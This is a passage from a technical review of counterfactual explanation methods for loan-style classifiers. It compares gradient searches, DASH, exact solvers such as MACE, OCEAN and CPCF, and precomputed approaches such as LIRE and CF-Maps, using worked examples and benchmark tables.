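Weakening the distance term makes a counterfactual easier to find, but it may be far from the original input. *Simple Steps to Success* (2023) compares DiCE with a method that recommends a series of small changes. For a logistic regression on credit card defaults, both methods had a success rate of 100%, but DiCE's counterfactuals were 35.3 units away, compared with 7.2 for the whole series of small changes. A high validity rate is therefore weak evidence that a gradient search has worked well.

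### Making trees differentiable

These methods do not work on tree ensembles, whose gradients are zero almost everywhere. The DiCE software also has model-agnostic modes, as *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (2025) notes, but those give up the advantage of gradients. Lucic and Haned (2019), in *FOCUS*, describe a way to keep it. FOCUS replaces every threshold test in the ensemble with a smooth curve. Instead of passing or failing the test "income is above $40,000", an applicant passes it to the degree

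1 / (1 + exp(σ(θ − x)))

where x is her income, θ is the threshold and σ sets the steepness. Suppose incomes span $100,000 and the software scales them to run from 0 to 1. At $32,000 the applicant is then 0.08 below the threshold. With σ = 10 she passes to a degree of 0.31, and the slope is large enough to guide a search. With σ = 100 the curve is much closer to the real test, but she passes to a degree of only 0.0003 and the slope is about 64 times smaller. A more faithful copy of the trees therefore gives less guidance to applicants far from a threshold.

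FOCUS uses the smooth copy only to choose which direction to move the input. It checks the decision on the original trees and keeps the prediction penalty on until that decision changes, so an error in the copy cannot make an invalid counterfactual look valid. The method needs every threshold and leaf value in the ensemble, which is closer to full parameter access than to gradient access.

Lucic and Haned found a valid counterfactual for every test input in all 42 of their experimental settings, but they tuned σ and three other hyperparameters on those same inputs, choosing values that gave every input a valid counterfactual. This weakens the evidence, because a bank would have to fix these values before the next applicant arrives. Lucic and Haned also removed all categorical features from the data.

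### How DASH searches

*DASH* (Pal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that uses gradients to propose candidates and then checks each one on the real network, rather than minimising a penalty. It works on ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The score of such a network is linear within each of many small regions, so its slope changes only at the borders between them.

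**Single-feature moves.** For each numerical feature j, DASH computes a Lipschitz bound Lⱼ, which limits how fast the score can change as that feature changes. To get the bound, it multiplies the absolute weights along each path from the feature to the output and sums the products. If the score is still short by Δ, a change to feature j alone must be at least Δ/Lⱼ to close the gap.

Suppose the applicant's score is 0.19 too low and the bound for income is 0.5 per $10,000. Any raise below $3,800 must fail, so DASH tries changes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times that amount in both directions, as well as the ends of the permitted range. The $7,600 raise fails and the $15,200 raise succeeds. For categorical features, DASH tries every permitted value.

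The bound doesn't account for paths that cancel each other out, so in a deep network it may be much larger than any actual slope. Even 32 times the minimum change could then be tiny, and DASH would have to rely on the ends of the range and its other moves.

**Gradient moves.** DASH selects up to 16 of the points that have not reached the target and computes the gradient at each. It estimates the distance to the decision boundary by dividing the shortfall by the size of the gradient. At the applicant's original income, the estimate is 0.19/0.2 = 0.95 units, or $9,500. This is exact because her score rises at a constant rate with income, and in general the estimate is exact if the move stays within one linear region. DASH tries multiples of the estimate from one eighth to 32 to allow for error.

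The direction depends on how the deployer measures distance. If distance is the sum of absolute changes (ℓ₁), DASH changes only the feature with the steepest slope. If it is straight-line distance (ℓ₂), DASH changes all features in proportion to their slopes. If it is the largest single change (ℓ∞), DASH changes all features by the same amount. DASH also tries versions that change at most 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 features.

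**Moves from the original input.** After several moves, the search may have reached a point by a roundabout route. DASH therefore takes the gradient at that point, returns to the original application and moves from it to where the gradient predicts the boundary. Pal and colleagues tested DASH without these moves on 900 queries. Every answer was still valid, but the share within 5% of the best known distance fell from 95.6% to 90.1%.

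**Ranking.** DASH keeps up to 16 unsuccessful points for the next round, a technique called beam search. It ranks them by the estimated total distance from the applicant to the boundary, assuming that the shortfall keeps shrinking at the same rate. Suppose one point is 0.4 units from the applicant and has cut the shortfall from 0.19 to 0.09. That is a reduction of 0.25 per unit, so the point should need another 0.36 units, for a total of 0.76. A point only 0.1 units away that has cut the shortfall to 0.17 ranks lower, because its estimated total is 0.95. DASH also gives priority to points that are some distance apart, and it drops any that are further from the applicant than its best valid answer.

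Before evaluating a candidate, DASH moves any numerical value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. It uses only permitted categories. If a feature cannot change, its range contains only its current value. If a feature can only rise, its current value is the minimum.

The search stops after at most ten rounds. If it has found a valid answer, DASH refines that answer by bisection. It repeatedly halves the interval between the answer and the original application, keeping the half that contains the boundary and leaving the categories as they are. Starting from the $15,200 raise, 20 halvings find the required $9,500 to within about 1.5 cents.

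Any point DASH returns is valid and permitted, because DASH checks both conditions on the real network. But that point may not be the closest counterfactual, and if DASH returns nothing, the bank cannot tell whether no permitted change would work or the search missed one.

### The comparison on 9,000 queries

Pal and colleagues tested DASH on four tabular data sets, two about credit, one about income and one about reoffending. For each data set, they trained three ReLU networks at each depth of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and selected 50 people per network. They ran every search under all three distance measures, which gives 9,000 queries per method. Each search ran on one processor thread for at most 60 seconds.

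The table shows DASH and five of the nine other methods in the comparison. The penalty method is by Wachter and colleagues. PGD-bisect and FAB come from research on adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input designed to fool a classifier. PGD-bisect follows the gradient within a fixed distance of the original input and uses bisection to find the smallest distance at which the classification changes. FAB repeatedly approximates the decision boundary as a flat surface and moves towards it.

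| Method | Valid and permitted | Also within 5% of the best distance found | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.061 s |
| PGD-bisect | 93.6% | 41.1% | 0.298 s |
| Penalty method | 93.0% | 37.5% | 1.583 s |
| FAB | 33.1% | 32.1% | 0.014 s |
| NICE | 98.9% | 14.6% | 0.023 s |
| DiCE | 94.5% | 8.0% | 0.001 s |

The "best distance found" is the smallest that any of the ten methods achieved, which may not be the smallest possible. It still seems to be a good approximation of the smallest possible distance. On the 3,448 queries where an exact solver proved the optimum, DASH always returned a valid answer, and 82.7% of its answers were within 1% of that optimum.

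NICE found valid counterfactuals for 98.9% of queries in Pal and colleagues' own test, which does not support their claim that sampling-based methods such as NICE often fail to find them. A bank that only wants to give everyone a valid answer quickly would raise its success rate by half a percentage point by switching to DASH, but the search would take more than twice as long.

DASH's main advantage over NICE is that its counterfactuals are closer to the input. NICE's median counterfactual was 1.49 times as far from the input as the best one found, while DASH's median matched the best. Part of this difference may come from DASH's final bisection, which needs only queries to the model, not gradients. NICE copies whole values from a neighbour and had no bisection step in the test. Adding one would take about 20 extra model calls per explanation, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the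 gap would remain.

FAB, by contrast, scored low because Pal and colleagues did not give it the constraints, so most of its answers violated them. It changed the decision on at least 90% of queries in every data set. Of its valid answers, 97% were within 5% of the best distance, compared with 95% for DASH. These valid answers may have come from easier queries, but a version of FAB that respected the constraints might compete with DASH. On one of the credit data sets, which has no categorical features and few constraints, FAB did better than DASH under the ℓ₁ measure at every depth except 2.

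DASH lost more clearly outside tabular data. Pal and colleagues also tested 784-pixel images of the digits 3 and 8, with no constraints beyond the range of each pixel and a limit of 360 seconds. FAB came within 5% of the best distance on 97% to 99% of queries, depending on the measure, while DASH did so on 45% to 61%. On gene activity in blood cells, with 50 numerical features, DASH led under ℓ₁ with about 71%, against 29% for the next best method. PGD-bisect reached 100% under both ℓ₂ and ℓ∞, while DASH reached at most 76% under ℓ₂ and 87% under ℓ∞, even on a graphics processor. DASH's advantage therefore seems to depend on the mix of numerical and categorical features and the constraints typical of credit applications.

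Two features of the experiment limit what a lender can conclude from it. Pal and colleagues wrote their own versions of all nine competing methods, so the results depend partly on how well they implemented and tuned them. They also selected only people whom the network had classified correctly, so the sample leaves out applicants whom a bank rejected by mistake, who have the most reason to contest the decision.

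Searching for the closest counterfactual also makes the result less plausible. On the credit data set where FAB did well, with networks of depth 8 and the ℓ₁ measure, DASH typically changed 2 of the 23 features and NICE changed 6. But DASH's counterfactuals were less like real records, with an average distance to the five nearest training examples of 0.42, compared with 0.29 for NICE. The penalty method typically changed 20 features, about half of them unnecessarily, even though its distance measure is meant to favour few changes. Gradient descent tends to leave many small changes that never reach zero, so a deployer who uses it needs a clean-up step like the one in DiCE.

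## The case for exact solvers that certify the answer

If a bank tells an applicant that a raise of $8,000 would have got her the loan, she will probably assume that $7,000 would not have been enough. None of the search methods above can confirm that $7,000 would have been too little, or prove that no permitted change would work. An exact solver uses a complete description of the classifier to produce an **optimality certificate**, a proof that no counterfactual is closer than the one it returns under the chosen distance and constraints.

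Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, object that a heuristic's answer depends on where the search starts, so the same person can get different explanations on different runs. They want optimal explanations to become a requirement over time. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, argue that heuristics may also be unfair, because they may give some people a near-minimal change and others a far larger one than they need.

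Khouna and colleagues did not measure this, but an experiment by Pal and colleagues on 9,000 queries supports it. On one query in ten, NICE either found no answer or returned one at least 6.3 times as far away as the closest known. Its median ratio was less than a quarter of that. The penalty method's median ratio was 1.19, but its worst tenth started at 18.6. DASH's worst tenth started at only 1.02, so a good heuristic can avoid most of the problem. These figures compare individual queries, so they don't show whether any group of people fares worse.

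### Formulas and a shrinking distance limit

MACE, a method by Karimi and colleagues, translates the classifier, the distance limit and the constraints into logical formulas. It then passes them to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that either finds values that make all the formulas true or proves that none exist.

Take the bank with three trees, which have thresholds at $36,000, $40,000 and $45,000 and approve by majority. Suppose only income may change, and incomes span $100,000. For the applicant who earns $32,000, the formulas are:

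(a₁ = 1 and income ≥ 36,000) or (a₁ = 0 and income < 36,000)

(a₂ = 1 and income ≥ 40,000) or (a₂ = 0 and income < 40,000)

(a₃ = 1 and income ≥ 45,000) or (a₃ = 0 and income < 45,000)

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ ≥ 2

|income − 32,000| / 100,000 ≤ δ

The first three lines describe the trees, the fourth requires approval, and the last limits the distance to δ. MACE starts with δ halfway between 0 and 1. It lowers δ if the solver finds a counterfactual and increases δ if the solver proves that there is none within that distance. Each call halves the interval that contains the smallest sufficient raise.

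| Call | δ | Highest income allowed | Result | Smallest sufficient raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | $82,000 | Found | At most $50,000 |
| 2 | 0.25 | $57,000 | Found | At most $25,000 |
| 3 | 0.125 | $44,500 | Found | At most $12,500 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | $38,250 | Proved impossible | $6,250 to $12,500 |
| 5 | 0.09375 | $41,375 | Found | $6,250 to $9,375 |
| 6 | 0.078125 | $39,812.50 | Proved impossible | $7,812.50 to $9,375 |

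After ten calls, the interval is less than $100 wide. MACE then returns the last counterfactual it found and the lower end of the interval. The solver has proved that no counterfactual exists below that lower end.

The certificate guarantees only that an answer's distance is within a certain tolerance of the smallest possible distance, which is the tolerance at which the halving stops. Karimi and colleagues used MACE to explain a random forest trained on credit data and compared its answers with the nearest existing record in the other class. MACE's answers were on average 39% as far away as that record with a tolerance of 0.001, and 3% as far with a tolerance of 0.00001. The smallest possible distances were so small that many answers at the looser tolerance were several times farther away than necessary, even though each was within 0.001 of the optimum.

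Exact solvers help much less on simple data. On the reoffending data, which cover about 5,300 people with five features each, MACE's answers for the random forest were only 6% closer than the nearest record.

Karimi and colleagues call MACE model-agnostic because it can encode many kinds of classifier. It accepts any model that can be written as a program with assignments, conditions and loops of fixed length, and they tested it on decision trees, random forests, logistic regression and neural networks. Encoding a model still requires all of its thresholds and weights.

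Exact distances also help a bank audit its model. For a random forest trained on census data, 20% of the nearest counterfactuals changed the person's age. When Karimi and colleagues held age fixed for these people, the distance to the nearest counterfactual doubled on average. Both distances are optimal to within the tolerance, so the increase comes from the forest itself, whereas with a heuristic part of it might have come from a worse search. Karimi and colleagues take the increase as a sign that the forest relies heavily on age.

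MACE's main weakness is that it runs slowly on neural networks. On the census data, with a tolerance of 0.001 and distance measured as the sum of changes, an explanation took 10 seconds for a decision tree and 56 seconds for a random forest. For a neural network with only two hidden layers of ten units, it took about nine and a half hours on average.

### Encoding a ReLU unit

Later work on neural networks replaced the logical formulas with **mixed-integer programming**. A mixed-integer program minimises a quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. To encode a ReLU unit, the program splits the unit's weighted sum z into a positive part p, which is the unit's output, and a negative part n, and adds a switch s:

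z = p − n

0 ≤ p ≤ U·s

0 ≤ n ≤ L·(1 − s)

s is 0 or 1

Here U is the highest value z can reach and L is how far z can fall below zero. When s is 1, n must be 0, so the output equals z. When s is 0, the output is 0.

Consider a network with a single unit. Let x be income in tens of thousands of dollars, so that the applicant has x = 3.2. The unit computes z = x − 3.5, the score is 0.3 + 0.4p, and the bank approves at 0.5. If incomes can range from $0 to $100,000, then U is 6.5 and L is 3.5, and the program is:

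minimise |x − 3.2| subject to

x − 3.5 = p − n

0 ≤ p ≤ 6.5s

0 ≤ n ≤ 3.5(1 − s)

0.3 + 0.4p ≥ 0.5

s is 0 or 1

If s is 0, p is 0 and the score stays at 0.3, so the bank rejects the application. If s is 1, the score reaches 0.5 only when p is at least 0.5, which requires x to be at least 4. Checking both values of s therefore proves that the smallest sufficient raise is $8,000.

A network with 512 units has 2⁵¹² combinations of switch settings, so no solver can check them one by one. Instead, the solver fixes some switches and lets the undecided ones take fractional values. This makes the problem easy to solve and gives a lower bound on the distance for every combination in that group. If the bound exceeds the distance of an answer the solver already has, no combination in the group can be better, so the solver discards them all.

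How much this saves depends on U and L. In the example, a fractional switch of s = 0.1 allows p = 0.5 and n = 0.8, which gives x = 3.2. The lower bound on the raise is then zero, which rules out nothing. If the bank considers only incomes from $30,000 to $45,000, U falls to 1 and L to 0.5. The lowest x the fractional problem allows is now 3.75, so the solver can immediately rule out any raise below $5,500. In a deep network, the limits for each layer depend on those for the layer before, so they tend to loosen with depth.

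Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, used mixed-integer programming to find nearest counterfactuals for neural networks. They report full coverage, guaranteed distances and running times comparable to those of gradient methods on the census, reoffending and credit data. According to Pal and colleagues, those networks had at most about 18,000 parameters. A network with eight layers of 64 units is larger, with around 30,000 parameters or more.

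### Exact search in tree ensembles

Parmentier and Vidal's method for tree ensembles, OCEAN, is also a mixed-integer program. For each tree, one unit of flow enters at the top and follows the branches down to a leaf. OCEAN uses one whole-number variable per level of the tree to choose between left and right. A tree with five levels of tests therefore needs five of these variables, compared with 32 if each leaf had its own. Parmentier and Vidal prove that these variables are enough to send the whole flow to a single leaf.

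The paths through different trees must also fit the same applicant. The bank's three trees have eight combinations of branches, but no income is both below $36,000 and above $45,000. OCEAN ties all the tests on a feature to a single value, which leaves four combinations:

| Income | Trees that approve | Decision | Smallest raise from $32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $36,000 | 0 | Reject | – |
| $36,000 to $39,999 | 1 | Reject | – |
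| $40,000 to $44,999 | 2 | Approve | $8,000 |
| $45,000 or more | 3 | Approve | $13,000 |

Parmentier and Vidal tested OCEAN on eight data sets, using forests of 100 trees and 20 people per data set. OCEAN's average times ranged from 0.5 to 3 seconds. MACE took 16 to 41 seconds on four of the data sets and exceeded the 15-minute limit on the others. Feature tweaking, an older heuristic that looks for alternative paths in each tree, took 3 to 29 seconds, and its answers were 1.4 to 31.7 times as far away as the optimal ones. On two data sets it found no valid answer. OCEAN was faster than feature tweaking and gave better answers, but the experiment did not include stronger heuristics such as NICE.

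Constraints are easy to add because each one is just another inequality. A bank can make one change imply another, or cap the total time the changes would take.

Optimal answers can still be implausible, because an exact solver returns the nearest approval even when it lies in a region with little training data. OCEAN can exclude these regions with an isolation forest, a set of random trees that separate unusual records from the rest after only a few splits. It requires the counterfactual to have a long enough average path through those trees. On one credit data set, none of the 20 unrestricted optimal answers met this requirement, and enforcing it raised the average distance to the counterfactual from 0.03 to 0.56. Khouna and colleagues found that 70% met it on the same data set, so the result seems to depend heavily on which people are sampled and how the isolation forest is set up.

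Khouna and colleagues also developed a faster solver, CPCF, which replaces each numerical value with the interval it falls in. For the three trees, income becomes a number from 0 to 3, because the trees treat all incomes within one row of the table alike. They compared CPCF with OCEAN on ten data sets, with 100 trees per ensemble and a 15-minute limit. Both solvers proved their answer optimal on more than 99% of queries. For forests that average their trees' class probabilities, CPCF's median time ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across the data sets, while OCEAN's ranged from 5.8 to 61.9 seconds. These times include setting up the problem.

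The same experiment casts doubt on Parmentier and Vidal's claim that an optimal explanation does not depend on the search that finds it. Several counterfactuals can share the smallest distance. On breast cancer data, 22% of CPCF's unrestricted answers passed the plausibility test, compared with 26% of OCEAN's, so the two solvers must have given different answers for some patients. A bank that switched solvers could therefore give the same applicant a different explanation that is also optimal.

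### What a time limit does to the guarantee

Finding the nearest counterfactual for a ReLU network is NP-hard, as Pal and colleagues note, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size. This is a worst-case result, and a solver may still be quick on many real networks. But a deployer has to set a time limit, and the solver may reach it before it has proved its answer or even found one.

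Pal and colleagues tested exact solvers on the same four tabular data sets as DASH. Each query again had 60 seconds, but four processor threads instead of one. The table shows the better of two mixed-integer methods over 600 queries at each depth, with distance measured as the sum of changes.

| Network depth | Valid answer | Certified optimum | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 2.0 s |
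| 4 | 81.0% | 46.8% | 60 s |
| 8 | 35.5% | 31.5% | 60 s |

At depth 4, about a third of the queries ended with a valid answer but no proof that it was optimal. At depth 8, nearly two thirds ended with no valid answer. DASH found valid answers for more than 99% of the same queries at every depth.

The method in the table works like MACE, repeatedly checking whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance. The other method minimises the distance directly, and at depth 8 it found valid answers for 2% of queries on one credit data set and for none on the other three data sets.

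The results at depth 8 also weaken the argument from fairness. The better solver answered 87% of queries on the credit data set with ten features, five of which the constraints freeze, but only 7% on the other credit data set and 2% on the census data. On the census data, its answers had a median distance of 0.017, compared with 0.694 for DASH, which answered every query. On the other credit data set, the medians were 0.032 and 0.436. The solver therefore finished mainly for people who had only just missed the desired decision. A bank that relied on it would leave most people who were further away without an explanation.

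A solver that stops early can still give a partial guarantee. If its best answer has a distance of 0.12 and it has ruled out everything below 0.08, the answer is at most 50% farther than necessary. Khouna and colleagues note that both CPCF and OCEAN provide such bounds. Pal and colleagues suggest combining DASH's answers with lower bounds from a solver, so that everyone with a valid answer gets it quickly and some also get a certificate. The proof would still be difficult, and the results at depth 4 suggest that it is often harder than finding the answer.

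### Guarantees that cover more than one point

An optimality certificate applies to a single altered application. If the applicant gets her raise but her savings also change, the certificate no longer applies. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) proposes an explanation that covers a region of possible applications. It lists the features to change, with their new values, and the features to keep as they are. The classifier will then give the new decision whatever values the other features take.

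Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a guarantor, or who has a job and also owns a home. The applicant has a job, rents and has no guarantor. The method first goes through her features and freezes each one that can stay the same while the decision still changes:

1. Without a guarantor she could still be approved, so the method freezes that feature.
2. With her job status frozen as well, she could still be approved by owning a home, so the method freezes it too.
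3. With housing also frozen, no change remains, so housing must change.

The method then takes the approved version, with a job, a home and no guarantor, and checks which of the frozen features it can release. It must keep the job fixed because approval depends on it, but it can release the guarantor, which makes no difference. The explanation is that the bank would approve her if she owned a home and kept her job, with or without a guarantor.

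The two stages together need at most two solver calls per feature. The method proves that no smaller subset of the listed changes would be enough, but a different set of changes might be shorter. Checking the features in another order could have given the guarantor as the answer. The method also doesn't measure distance, so it may recommend a much larger raise than necessary unless the deployer adds a step to minimise the size of the change.

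Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on 3,755 predictions from 21 data sets. It finished on all of them, averaging 2.1 seconds for boosted trees and 0.3 seconds for neural networks. The networks were small, with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units and at most 1,121 parameters, so these times do not show that the method would work on the deeper networks in Pal and colleagues' test.

The regions were much wider for trees, where on average 58% of the features were free to take any value, compared with 17% for the networks. For 22% of the network predictions, no feature was free and the guarantee covered only one point. Many of the networks' counterfactuals lay almost exactly on the decision boundary. Moving them away from it raised the average share of free features to 22% and lowered the share of single-point guarantees to 12%.

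They also checked the outputs of three heuristics against the same models, with no actionability constraints. DiCE returned a valid counterfactual for all but one of the predictions on trees and for every prediction on networks. Growing Spheres succeeded on 100% of predictions on trees and 98% on networks, and the penalty method on 92% and 89%. DiCE changed fewer features than the formal method in 13% of cases on trees and 20% on networks. On this evidence, a deployer without actionability constraints hardly needs an exact solver to get counterfactuals that are valid or that change few features.

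The heuristics asked for unnecessary changes. Ignatiev and colleagues applied the second stage of their method to the heuristics' counterfactuals, allowing it to release changed features as well. If it can release a changed feature, the new decision holds whatever value that feature takes, including the original one, so the person didn't need to change it. This happened for 23% of DiCE's counterfactuals on trees and 9% on networks, and for 99% of the penalty method's on trees and 83% on networks. A bank with full access to its model could run the same check on any heuristic's counterfactual and remove the unnecessary changes before showing it to the applicant.

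## The case for computing in advance

OCEAN, the exact solver for tree ensembles, sets up and solves a new optimisation problem for every applicant, even though the bank's forest is the same each time. The bank could instead work out in advance, once per model, where its forest approves applicants, so that each explanation becomes a quick lookup. *Counterfactual Maps* presents this as the way to make exact answers fast enough for interactive use. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), in *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*, add that searching a fixed list takes a predictable time, while the running times of mixed-integer solvers vary greatly.

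### Searching leaf by leaf

The leaves of a forest's trees are a natural list of places to look for a counterfactual. Tolomei, Haines and colleagues (2017) use them in Feature Tweaking, the method presented in *Interpretable Predictions of Tree-based Ensembles via Actionable Feature Tweaking*. Feature Tweaking runs entirely at query time, but later methods that compute in advance build on it.

For each tree that rejects the applicant, Feature Tweaking goes through the leaves where that tree would approve. It sets each feature tested on the path to the leaf to a value just past its threshold, by a margin ε. It then runs the altered application through the whole forest and keeps it as a candidate if the forest approves. The method returns the candidate that changes the original application least.

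Feature Tweaking can fail because changing one tree's vote may not change the majority. Suppose a bank uses three trees that each test one feature: an income of at least $40,000, savings of at least $10,000, and home ownership. The bank approves an application when at least two trees approve it. If an applicant fails all three tests, Feature Tweaking tries three altered applications, each of which passes only one test. The forest rejects all three, so the method returns nothing. Raising both income and savings to those thresholds would have worked, but no single leaf requires both.

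Tolomei and colleagues tested the method at Yahoo, on a forest of 1,000 trees that predicted whether visitors would stay on an advertiser's page. They reported "ad coverage", the share of low-quality ads for which the method could recommend changes, three years before Karimi and colleagues claimed 100% coverage. Ad coverage was 58.5% when the method moved values past a tree's thresholds by a margin of 0.01 standard deviations, 77.4% at 0.5, and 63.2% at 1. Widening the margin probably moves values past thresholds in other trees too, which at first adds votes for the desired class and later removes them. It also tends to make the recommended changes larger.

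*Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) uses a variant that computes the smallest change needed to reach each leaf instead of relying on a fixed margin. The paper's reasons for choosing the method are its speed and its ability to handle further constraints, and the paper's parallel implementation runs faster than the public ones. The variant still considers one leaf at a time, so it would also fail in the example.

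### Live regions

To avoid this failure, a method has to consider all the trees at once. An application reaches one leaf in each tree, and the combination of leaves defines a box in feature space, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. The forest gives the same output everywhere in the box. But there are far too many boxes to list. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada counted more than a million on small data sets with only a handful of trees.

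Their method, LIRE, keeps only the boxes that contain at least one real record, which they call live regions, so there are never more live regions than records. To prepare, LIRE runs every record through the forest, notes which leaves it reaches, and stores the limits of the resulting box with the forest's prediction. With N records and T trees of average depth Δ, this takes on the order of N·T·Δ steps.

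For a query x, LIRE computes the distance to every stored box of the desired class. If a box runs from aₖ to bₖ in feature k, the distance is:

d(x, box) = Σₖ max(aₖ − xₖ, 0, xₖ − bₖ)

LIRE measures the distance from an input to a box by adding up how far each feature lies outside the box's limits. It picks the closest box and moves each feature that is outside the limits to the nearer one. With M boxes and D features, a query takes on the order of M·D steps. A laptop can search a million boxes with 100 features in under a second.

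In the earlier example, the bank has income thresholds of $36,000, $40,000 and $45,000. If the nearest approved customer earns $42,000, NICE would copy that value, and its counterfactual for the applicant on $32,000 would require a raise of $10,000. LIRE has stored the customer's box, which runs from $40,000 to just under $45,000, so its counterfactual would require a raise of $8,000.

Like NICE, and for much the same reason, LIRE always finds a valid answer if the forest puts at least one record in the desired class. That answer is never further from the applicant than the nearest such record, because the record lies inside one of the boxes. LIRE also handles constraints better. If age cannot change from 39, NICE needs an approved customer aged exactly 39, while LIRE needs only an approved box that includes age 39, even if the customer in that box is 44. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada apply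 such limits by trimming the boxes in advance and discarding any that become empty.

LIRE's answers can be farther away than necessary. If no customer earned between $40,000 and $45,000, LIRE would have no box there and would return $45,000. The gap tends to widen as a forest grows, because the number of boxes keeps increasing while the number of live ones cannot exceed the number of records. With 100 trees and straight-line distance, LIRE's answers were about twice as far away as OCEAN's on breast cancer data and about 11 times as far on spam data, averaged over only ten queries per data set. But LIRE took 1.3 seconds per query on a forest of 1,000 trees with 2,400 features, where OCEAN exceeded its limit of 500 seconds.

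Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada also expect the answers to be realistic, since every live region contains a real record. The record is weaker evidence of realism than it seems, because LIRE returns the point in the box that is nearest the applicant, and in a large box that point can be far from the record.

*Efficient and Effective Counterfactual Explanations for Random Forests* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) combines the two approaches in a method called EECE. According to *Counterfactual Maps*, EECE generates candidates from single leaves, as Feature Tweaking does, but with a better representation of the trees and a better search. It then adds LIRE's live regions to the candidates, so it always has a valid answer to return.

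### Mapping the whole forest

CF-Maps, the method in *Counterfactual Maps*, keeps the boxes that LIRE leaves out. This is feasible because many neighbouring boxes lead to the same decision and can be merged. The bank's three trees divide income into four ranges, but these merge into two boxes, one below $40,000, where the bank rejects, and one from $40,000 up, where it approves.

CF-Maps gets its boxes from an existing technique, born-again trees, which replaces a forest with a single tree that makes exactly the same decisions. One version of the technique finds the fewest possible boxes but needs a lot of time and memory. CF-Maps uses a faster version that may produce more boxes, because the extra boxes slow queries only moderately.

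It then stores the boxes for each class in a KD-tree, an index that repeatedly splits a collection in two by position. Each node records a bounding box, the smallest box that encloses everything below it. The distance from an applicant to a bounding box is a lower bound on her distance to every box inside it.

Suppose an applicant has an income of $32,000 and savings of $2,000, and distance is the total change in dollars. The forest approves in four boxes, which the index holds in two groups:

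| Group | Box | Income | Savings | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | $40,000 or more | Any | $8,000 |
| 1 | B | $35,000 to $39,999 | $6,000 or more | $7,000 |
| 2 | C | $20,000 to $34,999 | $15,000 or more | $13,000 |
| 2 | D | Below $20,000 | $30,000 or more | $40,001 |

The bounding box of group 1 covers incomes of at least $35,000 with any savings, so it is $3,000 from the applicant. The bounding box of group 2 covers incomes below $35,000 with savings of at least $15,000, so it is $13,000 away. The search opens group 1 first because its bounding box is closer, and finds box B $7,000 away. Nothing in group 2 can be closer than $13,000, so the search stops without computing the distance to C or D. The nearest point of B gives the explanation that the forest would have approved the applicant with $3,000 more income and $4,000 more in savings.

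This strategy of discarding groups by their bounds is called branch and bound, and it guarantees an optimal answer. The boxes cover the whole feature space and the forest's decision is constant within each, so the nearest approved application must be the nearest point of some approved box. The search skips a group only when its bound shows that no box inside is closer than the best one found so far. The proof holds whether distance is measured as a straight line, the sum of changes or the largest single change.

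The nearest point of a box lies on its boundary, where a test such as "more than $40,000" still fails. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada suggest tightening the box's limits slightly to keep the answer inside.

CF-Maps can apply rules that hold for everyone during preprocessing, by removing boxes. It can add rules for one person to the distance at query time without rebuilding the index, for instance as a prohibitive penalty for changing a feature that must stay fixed.

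### The experiment on five data sets

*Counterfactual Maps* compares its method, CF-Maps, with five others on random forests of 100 trees of depth 5. The data sets cover breast cancer (BC), reoffending (CP), credit (FI), diabetes (PD) and types of wheat seed (SE). Each method explained 1,000 predictions per forest, and the results are averaged over five random seeds. The first table gives the times for the two exact methods, CF-Maps and OCEAN. Its last column gives the number of queries after which CF-Maps has taken less total time than OCEAN.

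| Data set | OCEAN, preparation | OCEAN, 1,000 queries | CF-Maps, preparation | CF-Maps, 1,000 queries | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 3.0 s | 1,143 s | 557 s | 45.2 s | 505 queries |
| CP | 5.0 s | 619 s | 0.2 s | 1.4 s | First query |
| FI | 5.9 s | 1,273 s | 0.9 s | 17.6 s | First query |
| PD | 13.9 s | 42,983 s | 467 s | 32.1 s | 11 queries |
| SE | 2.9 s | 5,069 s | 120 s | 8.5 s | 24 queries |

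The break-even point is the extra preparation time divided by the time saved per query. On BC, CF-Maps takes 554 seconds longer to prepare and saves about 1.098 seconds per query, so its total time is lower from the 505th query onward. On PD, it takes 453.1 seconds longer to prepare and saves 42.95 seconds per query, so its total time is lower from the 11th.

Preparation time depends more on the type of features than on the number of records. FI has 10,459 records and takes under a second, while PD has 768 and takes almost eight minutes. All the features in PD are numerical, which gives the trees many different thresholds and therefore many boxes, whereas FI has only categorical and binary features. A lender whose model uses income in dollars will therefore probably have preparation times closer to PD's than to FI's, although FI is the credit data set.

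The index can also be large, taking up 1.8 gigabytes for BC and 3.2 for PD, compared with about 23 kilobytes for CP. Even so, an average query on BC visited only about 2,700 of the 2.5 million nodes.

The second table shows how long each of the other methods took to answer 1,000 queries, without preparation, and how far away its valid answers were, as a multiple of the optimal distance.

| Data set | LIRE | EECE | Feature Tweaking | Feature Tweaking, failures | DiCE | DiCE, failures |
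|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 1.3 s, 2.3× | 19.8 s, 1.2× | 107 s, 1.6× | 93.2% | 1,951 s, 2.8× | 2.2% |
| CP | 1.2 s, 1.1× | 67.9 s, 1.0× | 239 s, 1.0× | 41.4% | 1,483 s, 1.0× | 15.1% |
| FI | 23.6 s, 1.3× | 64.1 s, 1.3× | 732 s, 1.0× | 63.0% | 1,885 s, 1.3× | 16.6% |
| PD | 2.4 s, 2.4× | 28.7 s, 1.1× | 178 s, 3.2× | 79.3% | 1,278 s, 4.4× | 1.0% |
| SE | 0.5 s, 3.4× | 17.9 s, 2.3× | 55.6 s, 1.9× | 78.5% | 866 s, 4.8× | 1.0% |

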